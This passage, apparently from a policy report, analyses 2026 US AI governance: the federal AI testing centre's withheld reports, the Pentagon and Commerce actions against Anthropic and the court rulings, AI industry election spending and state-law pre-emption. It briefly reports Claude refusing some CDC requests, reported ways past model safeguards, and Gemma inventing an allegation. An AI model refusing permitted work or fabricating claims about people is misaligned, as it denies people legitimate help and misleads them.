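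Members of both parties objected to the pause. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", in a letter published on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its findings help American developers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August Khanna (2026), the Democrat who later opposed the White House accord, asked Lutnick to justify the block.

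Khanna also complained that the centre's newest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI Action Plan had called for the centre to study the subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate". That wording leaves officials free to publish nothing, but it does not explain why the centre stopped covering the subject.

The lack of public reports also affected the argument over Anthropic's Fable 5, which the Commerce Department restricted in June. Mitchell's *SCOOP* quotes Anthropic as saying that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Without a public report from the centre, outsiders had only Anthropic's account of the tests.

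### Fall's resignation and the move towards the White House

Fall resigned in July, after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department had not said so when it announced the appointment in April. Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted him. The evidence that anyone forced Fall out is much weaker than in Burns's case. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

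The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that on 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". That order seems to be why CAISI became CAISSI. The new term is the president's own preference, but the order applies across the government and does not single out the centre.

Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre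 six months earlier.

In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said the White House had recently asked people at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department. That overstates its independence, because the president can dismiss the department's head.

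Critics told the AP they feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the change thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. They have a point, since Congress gives the centre only $10 million a year. Transformer adds that the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Fable 5, even though Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. The centre might do more good if the president's advisers listened to it.

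The unnamed sources in these reports come from the White House, the Commerce Department and outside government. They have different interests but agree that the White House has become more involved, so it probably has. None of them says that anyone has changed a test result. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

### Applying the four tests to the centre

Fall's resignation is missing from the table because no clear evidence shows that anyone ordered it.

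| Step | General? | Public? | Reasoned? | Open to review? | What rests on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Congress | Nothing important |
| Replacing Burns, April 2026 | No | The change was, the motive was not | Barely | No | The link to Anthropic, and Commerce's denial that he had started work |
| Pause on reports, June 2026 | Yes, as far as is known | No | Only through the press | Congress can ask questions | The order itself and the reason for it |
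| Renaming, autumn 2026 | Yes | Yes | Little reason needed | Yes, by Congress | Nothing important |
| Reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | Not clear | No | Only through the press | Hardly, without a written order | The arrangement itself and the reason for it |

The administration was open about changing the centre's name and mission, the steps that mattered least, but the public learned from leaks about the limits on publishing and the new line to the White House. Secrecy doesn't prove a bad motive, and officials gave plausible reasons for both of these steps. But if an official asked the centre to soften a report on a company friendly to the administration, outsiders would probably never know.

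*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, published in June 2026 by the Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI. The US testing centre's record supports a narrower complaint, that the public cannot tell what the centre has left out of its published findings. Nobody has shown that the findings themselves are wrong.

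Some members of Congress want to give the centre a legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would set out its duties in law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer reports that House rules prevented a larger increase. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, partly because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth. A separate draft would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors.

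A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or rewrite its mission, but it would do less about the problems of 2026 unless it also dealt with publication and removal. A simple procedure based on McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's argument would require the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date, unless a named official gave Congress a written reason for withholding it. Officials could still keep dangerous details secret.

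## Government action against one company: Anthropic in 2026

The US government used security powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of its models. Critics suspected punishment in both cases, while officials said they were protecting national security. The Pentagon case went to court, so the public can read the memos and emails behind it, unlike those behind the changes at the testing centre.

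### A contract dispute over two uses of Claude

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without a human decision. The terms allowed much else, including offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use, so the limits existed only in the contract. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

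The limits caused no recorded trouble for most of two years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract.

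Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods, to obtain Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

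The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the supply-chain label. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which, read literally, would have barred even a caterer on an army base from using Claude.

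### The Pentagon's reasons

A buyer may refuse a supplier's conditions, and a military has better reasons to do so than most buyers. Commanders may have only minutes to act on information they cannot share. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Congress and the courts already restrict what the military may do. If every supplier added its own restrictions, unelected executives would decide which lawful operations could go ahead.

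The Pentagon also had some reason to worry about how Claude would behave. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Anthropic then worked to fix. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told officials that the company had no objection to it. Nobody can fully inspect a large model, so testers might miss a change Anthropic made to a later version to reflect its own moral views.

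*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) presents the position of a think tank close to the administration. Joel Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in military operations when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

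Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. The lawsuits were about the further steps it took.

### Two laws against sabotage

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive contracts without the usual procedure for banning a contractor. Hegseth's formal papers of 3 March relied on two statutes, each with its own route to court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

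| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | As part of a defence law for 2011 | 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The conduct | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the company beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required, unless national security is urgent |
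| Court | California federal court | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result by late November | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won 2–1 on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

The outcome of much of the litigation depended on the wording in the second and third rows. An American supplier with a security clearance is certainly a "person", but it is hard to call it an "adversary". "Subvert" also suggests secrecy, which "manipulate" does not require.

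### The California court finds retaliation

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes the judge's reasoning that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

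Lin's final ruling in August found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could then still win by proving that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had kept quiet.

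The government did not contest the discouraging effect, so the argument was mostly about motive. Lin relied on the two social media posts and on a four-page memo by Michael, which was the only analysis behind the designation. The memo listed several reasons why the risk had grown, including the contract terms. Another was that Anthropic had begun behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

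At the second stage, the Pentagon's own conduct weakened its case. Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post and was negotiating the contract himself. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that the country needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage.

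The government's technical argument changed during the case. In mid-March Michael said that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

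Lin found that the designation also violated section 3252 and denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had told Congress that milder measures would not work but had not discussed any. The government's lawyers admitted that no statute supported his ban on other companies' dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

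At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company criticising the president. The government's lawyer declined to say yes or no.

### The Washington court sides with the Pentagon

The section 4713 case went against Anthropic from the start. On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but thought it would be worse to force the military to keep "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during an armed conflict. They also noted that the publicity might have helped Anthropic's business, and that the company had not shown that the dispute had silenced it.

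The judges left the legal questions open, describing them as "novel and difficult", and ordered a fast schedule because Anthropic's objections were substantial. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, nonetheless called their decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas, both Trump appointees, upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

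The judges disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, sets out both readings in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Katsas, writing for the majority, found nothing in section 4713 that required a bad motive or secrecy. To "manipulate" a product could mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function could mean to refuse permission. On this reading, the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

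Henderson read the same list of verbs, along with the law's history in Congress, as describing deliberate subversion by "nefarious actors" using deception. Henderson objected that the majority's reading makes a supply-chain risk of any contractor able and willing to enforce a limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

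I think the dissent is only partly right. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" do suggest that the words beside them also describe hostile acts. But Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary", which gives the majority's reading some support.

For the retaliation claim, the majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, and held that Anthropic had not done so. Henderson did not decide the question. Long extracts in Reason, a libertarian magazine, show that Katsas and Rao drew conclusions nearly opposite to Lin's from the same events.

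| Event | Katsas and Rao | Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Two quiet years before the dispute | Anthropic was already campaigning for AI safety, so its speech was not the cause | The limits were already in the contract, so the limits alone were not the cause |
| Talks continued after Amodei criticised military uses of AI in January | The Pentagon was not punishing criticism | Officials could seek a private deal and still make a public example of the company |
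| Hegseth's post of 27 February | Harsh in tone, but about a refused contract term | Direct evidence that he was punishing the company's attitude and views |

Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and a public criticism, so the timing of the government's action cannot settle the disagreement.

The breadth of the government's response is better evidence of its motive. Keeping Claude out of military systems is a natural reaction to a refused contract term. But barring a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work hurts Anthropic without improving military security. Lin reviewed that ban, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The evidence of punishment is therefore strong for the wider measures and much more evenly balanced for the exclusion.

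On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases.

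### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

While the Pentagon case was pending, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the department most likely used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Published export rules set out which products need a licence for which destinations, and they apply to every company. An is-informed letter adds a requirement for one company, which must then get a licence for the sales the letter describes, even if its competitors do not need one. Officials send the letter when they decide that a product might contribute to a forbidden use, such as developing weapons of mass destruction. The government does not publish the letter.

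Commerce has often used such letters for chips. In August 2022, for example, it told Nvidia to get licences before selling two of its best AI chips to China. The letter restricted those sales while officials wrote public rules for the whole industry, which Commerce issued about six weeks later.

Commerce can issue an is-informed letter quickly partly because no other department has to vote on it. By contrast, a committee that includes the Defense, State and Energy departments must agree before Commerce adds a foreign company to the Entity List, its public list of restricted buyers. Commerce can therefore send a letter without persuading anyone outside the department that the danger is real or the remedy sensible.

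The letter to Anthropic was far broader than the letters about chips. It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, so Anthropic shut the models down worldwide. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days.

### Was the security concern real?

Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse. The company called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too.

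Officials had reasons to be more worried. In April Anthropic itself had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Safeguards made the public release of a similar model acceptable two months later. If someone had found a way past them, waiting could have given criminals and foreign intelligence services time to use it, and explaining the problem in public could have shown them how. No statute lets officials simply order a dangerous model off the market, so an export letter may have been the only tool that worked fast enough. The official who spoke to Politico called it a last resort.

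However, the nationality rule was poorly matched to the danger, because it would have locked out a Canadian hospital while leaving an American criminal free to exploit the weakness. It worked as a safety measure only because Anthropic could not apply it as written.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security describes the power as one over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, which does not obviously cover a model whose main danger is hacking. Using a model over the internet also may not count as an export, since the user never receives the model itself. The 2018 act exempts most of these decisions from the law under which courts normally review agencies. Anthropic could still have claimed a constitutional violation such as retaliation, but it would have had trouble arguing merely that the decision was unreasonable. Commerce withdrew the letter before any court ruled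 on these questions.

### Signs of security and signs of punishment

In both cases the closest comparison is OpenAI, which announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater". If OpenAI truly accepted all lawful uses, the Pentagon had a reason to treat the two companies differently. If OpenAI's contract contained limits much like Anthropic's, there would be a much stronger case that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic.

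In the Commerce case, the later request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 suggests a general worry about powerful models rather than a grudge against one developer. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, which might reflect how willing each company was to cooperate or how well each got on with the White House. If other models shared the weakness, as Anthropic said, officials also needed a reason to act against only one.

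Criteria published in advance would have made these comparisons easier. Hegseth announced in January that all AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use", but he did not announce that a supplier who refused could be treated as a supply-chain risk. Before 2026, neither statute had an obvious connection with an open disagreement over contract terms. The Commerce letter had no public criteria, so other developers could not tell whether their own safeguards were good enough.

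The timing supports the government's case better in June than in March. In June, Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's public launch, when a newly found weakness would have mattered most. In March, the Pentagon decided first and assessed the risk afterwards. Commerce officials might have withdrawn their letter quickly because Anthropic had fixed the problem, or because they had already made their point.

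The cases also differ in what officials said publicly. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics in the announcements themselves. Commerce gave no public explanation in June, so its public statements offer no similar evidence of political motive, but people had to guess at its reasons. Just Security noted that some observers were already linking the letter to the Pentagon dispute, and suggested that the department could end the speculation by describing the threat and what a company had to do about it.

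Together, these facts are good evidence that politics influenced the Pentagon's wider measures. The evidence on the Commerce letter supports complaints of secrecy and excessive breadth more than complaints of punishment.

### How other companies learn to comply in advance

A government can change how companies behave without using such powers often. Suppose Halden, the invented developer from earlier sections, earns $50 million a day and is considering publicly criticising a military AI programme. Its lawyers see a 2% chance that officials will respond by ordering its main product shut down for 18 days. The shutdown would cost $900 million in revenue, so the expected cost of speaking is $18 million. Few companies would pay that much to publish an opinion. Winning in court later might not help, because a company usually cannot recover such losses from the government.

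Customers may react to government action before any court can rule on it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic after the February announcements, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Several agencies began cutting off access on the day of Trump's post. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

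Complying in advance can benefit the public, as when developers test their safeguards more carefully because Commerce might restrict a weak model. But developers can do this only if they know what officials will check. When the criteria are secret, the safest course is to please officials generally, by accepting their contract terms, delaying a launch when asked and keeping criticism private. The September ruling adds to the pressure on defence suppliers, because an openly stated limit on military use of a product can now count as a supply-chain risk.

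Anthropic kept speaking, and Amodei published two long policy proposals after the letter and the start of the lawsuits. Its competitors were more careful. The D.C. Circuit's list of those who filed briefs for Anthropic includes trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google "in their personal capacities", but neither company under its own name. The two companies may have stayed out because Anthropic is a rival, or because they also sell to the Pentagon.

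## Legislatures: election spending, pre-emption and partisan inquiries

Legislators may also comply with an industry's wishes in advance if they fear a well-funded opponent at the next election. An industry can capture a legislature this way without buying votes, and sometimes without spending much.

### How an industry can win before a vote

Suppose ten legislators are each thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill, and an industry fund can afford heavy advertising against two of them. If all ten sponsor the bill together, each faces a one-in-five chance of attack, but a legislator who goes first and alone is almost certain to be attacked. Each has a reason to wait for the others, and if they all wait, the fund keeps its money for the next election. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan modelled such threats in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). In their model, interest groups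 influence politicians partly by threatening to fund their rivals, so donation records show only a small part of the influence.

The cryptocurrency industry gave politicians reason to take the threat of election spending seriously in 2024, when its super PACs spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who chaired the Senate banking committee. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation and supporting friendly ones in both parties.

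Party leaders and committee chairs decide which bills get a vote, so a company that persuades one chair may not need to persuade anyone else. In California, the appropriations committees decide on hundreds of bills in a single sitting with almost no debate. The bills they hold back fail without a recorded vote that legislators would have to defend. But most bills in any legislature fail, usually because they lack support or time, so a bill's failure is weak evidence of capture.

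### Two networks of AI money

Two groups of AI investors and companies used super PACs in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard.

Leading the Future's main committee reported in its *FEC Form 3X* (2026) that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Its next filing, the *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists another $25 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and $51.1 million in hand at the end of March. The network's total may be much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules* (2026) puts it at over $125 million. The difference could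 be pledges, or money given to the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors. Campaign Legal Center has also complained to the Federal Election Commission that two of the network's committees hid their spending by paying through shell companies.

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) barred the group from using this money to influence elections, but the money can still support election spending indirectly, by paying for public education while other donors' money pays for campaign advertising. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Public First Action gave about $15.4 million to the network's committee for Democratic candidates, but the public cannot see who supplied it. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Transformer points out the irony of such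 secrecy in a group that campaigns for AI companies to be transparent.

The table draws mainly on Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and its companion page, *Public First*, which compile official filings. The figures for the Bores race come from Transformer's tracker and its page on the committee Think Big (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit arm; Anthropic employees, $3.2 million to the super PACs |
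| Election spending | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, by October |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.16 million against | $15.03 million for |

Both networks are forms of industry influence. If Anthropic's money helped to pass a strict law that protected Anthropic and made the public worse off, that would be capture just as much as a weak law bought by its rivals.

### The Bores primary

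Alex Bores, a New York legislator and former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Bores ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the June 2026 Democratic primary would in effect choose the winner.

Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Its advertisements instead attacked Bores over a past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Bores had left Palantir over concerns about its immigration work, and that one of Leading the Future's donors was a Palantir co-founder. Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating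 AI.

Public First and its allies then spent more than Leading the Future. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that three AI-focused groups together spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores. Early in the race, the two sides gave Transformer polls with very different results, and each claimed its own advertisements were working (*Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

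Leading the Future therefore helped keep one sponsor of AI regulation out of Congress, but another supporter of AI safety won the seat, and the attacks made Bores nationally known. Even a clumsy attack can still work as a threat to legislators elsewhere. They might notice that Bores needed $15 million from a committee that spent only $18.5 million on all its candidates, and that few others could expect so much help. Almost all of Leading the Future's negative spending went against Bores, so it is hard to tell whether the network was making an example of him or decided afterwards that attacks were not worthwhile. If the threat worked, fewer legislators will sponsor strict AI bills in 2027, particularly in states where the industry has money to spend.

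### What the money bought in November

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms and that opposition to data centres helped them in several important races. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay on a competitive general election. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) adds that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

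The networks also backed many winners, but mostly in seats those candidates were likely to win anyway. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) considers the crypto and AI groups together and concludes that their candidates won the races that were never in doubt, but that most of their money in competitive races backed losers.

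These results fit earlier research. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party. That may be why the AI groups concentrated on primaries, but the Bores race shows that opposing spending can cancel out this advantage.

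Political donations can buy access to legislators. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. When the request described the supporters as donors, senior staff and members of Congress were three to four times as likely to attend. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found in *Buying Time* (1990) that donations were associated with more work by friendly members in committee, where they can change or block a bill before most legislators see it.

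The evidence that donations change recorded votes is weaker. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) and found that most estimates showed no significant effect in the expected direction. Campaign Legal Center's claim that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought" goes beyond this evidence. But studies of recorded votes cannot detect when spending deters legislators from introducing a bill. Donors may also spend on safe seats to get meetings with people who will hold power for years. According to Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, AI industry sources gave $42 million to support Donald Trump, who was not on the ballot, possibly for the same reason.

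### Three attempts to override state AI laws

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which does not. It can also forbid states from regulating a subject without setting a federal rule.

The first big attempt took this last form in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. The moratorium took up less than two of the bill's more than 1,000 pages, and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. The bill also contained the president's tax cuts, so few Republicans would have voted it down over AI.

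To fit the Senate's budget rules, senators turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to the moratorium. Republicans tried to save it by cutting the period to five years and exempting some children's safety laws, but that compromise collapsed. Control of the agenda had carried the moratorium through one chamber, but when senators voted on it separately on 1 July, they removed it 99 to 1. An attempt to put similar language into the annual defence bill failed later that year.

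On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to achieve some of the same ends by executive order. The order could not repeal state laws, because only Congress, the Constitution or a valid federal regulation can displace them. It used three indirect methods instead:

1. The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states, for example on the ground that a law interfered with trade between states.
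2. The Commerce Department had to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
3. The president's advisers had to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave some areas alone, including child safety and states' own purchases of AI.

Each method gives officials discretion. A task force that chooses which states to sue could choose them by party, although a court would still have to agree that the law was invalid. The broadband condition is harder for courts to check, since a state might weaken its law to protect its funding before any judge ruled.

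In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations opposing both state regulation of AI development and a new federal AI regulator. Members of Congress have since drafted bills that combine pre-emption with some federal duties, including the bipartisan draft that would temporarily suspend certain state laws and the House draft with two revenue tiers. Congress had enacted none of them by early December. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it with Democrats in control.

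### One national rule or none

The case for a single national rule is strong for frontier models. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily give it different safeguards in each state. If California's requirements shape that model, they affect people in Ohio who cannot vote in California. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and even a company that never has to change its product needs lawyers to find out which of the resulting laws apply. The federal government also has classified information about cyberattacks and weapons that no state can match. A single national law would let journalists and campaign groups follow one set of negotiations instead of fifty.

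Opponents of the moratorium answered that Congress would be removing state rules without setting a national one. Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt while AI was changing so fast. If California and New York could not enforce their laws, no American statute would require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework. Supporters of pre-emption reply that liability law and the companies' own commitments would remain, but neither substitutes for a duty to disclose risks before harm occurs.

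Mortgage lending offers a partial test of pre-emption. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state laws against abusive loans without setting equally strict rules of its own. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (Lei Ding and colleagues, 2012) found that, in states with strong laws, some types of loan from the exempted lenders became riskier relative to those from lenders still under state law. Mortgages differ from AI models, and banks at least had a federal regulator. But the case shows that pre-emption can remove protections years before Congress replaces them. Congress did not do so for mortgages until 2010.

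The timing of pre-emption therefore matters as much as its scope. A law that suspended state rules only once equivalent federal duties were in force would give companies a single standard without a gap in oversight. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes blocking state AI rules as a main purpose of Leading the Future's spending. The network says it wants Congress to lead, and a good test of that is whether it would accept a law that kept state rules in place until federal ones took effect.

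### Inquiries into political bias

Legislators can pressure AI companies without passing a law. A committee chair can ask for documents, call executives to a hearing and, if they refuse, issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand. American courts require a subpoena to serve a legislative purpose, but they rarely examine the chair's motives.

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. He gave them two weeks to hand over their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether officials had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. The committee had published a report in December 2024 accusing that administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech.

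Reporters noticed that the list left out xAI, the company of Elon Musk, who was then working for President Trump. The omission has an innocent explanation, though it looked like selective enforcement. The 16 companies listed were exactly those that had signed Biden's voluntary commitments on AI safety, and xAI had not signed. Those commitments were a reasonable place to look for government pressure.

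The period Jordan chose is better evidence of partisanship. The letters concerned only the previous administration, run by the other party. The Trump administration's later purchasing conditions on ideological bias also put pressure on companies over what their models say, though openly. An inquiry into government influence over AI speech that ignored one party's influence would be incomplete even if all its questions were fair. Jordan's subject was still legitimate, since secret pressure on companies to suppress lawful opinions would itself be politicisation.

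A letter can affect a product more directly. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wrote to Google to complain that its Gemma model had invented a sexual assault allegation against her, which she called part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers by other means. The invented allegation was a serious defect whatever its cause, so Google may have had good reason to act. It would be more worrying if companies corrected errors about powerful politicians faster than errors about other people.

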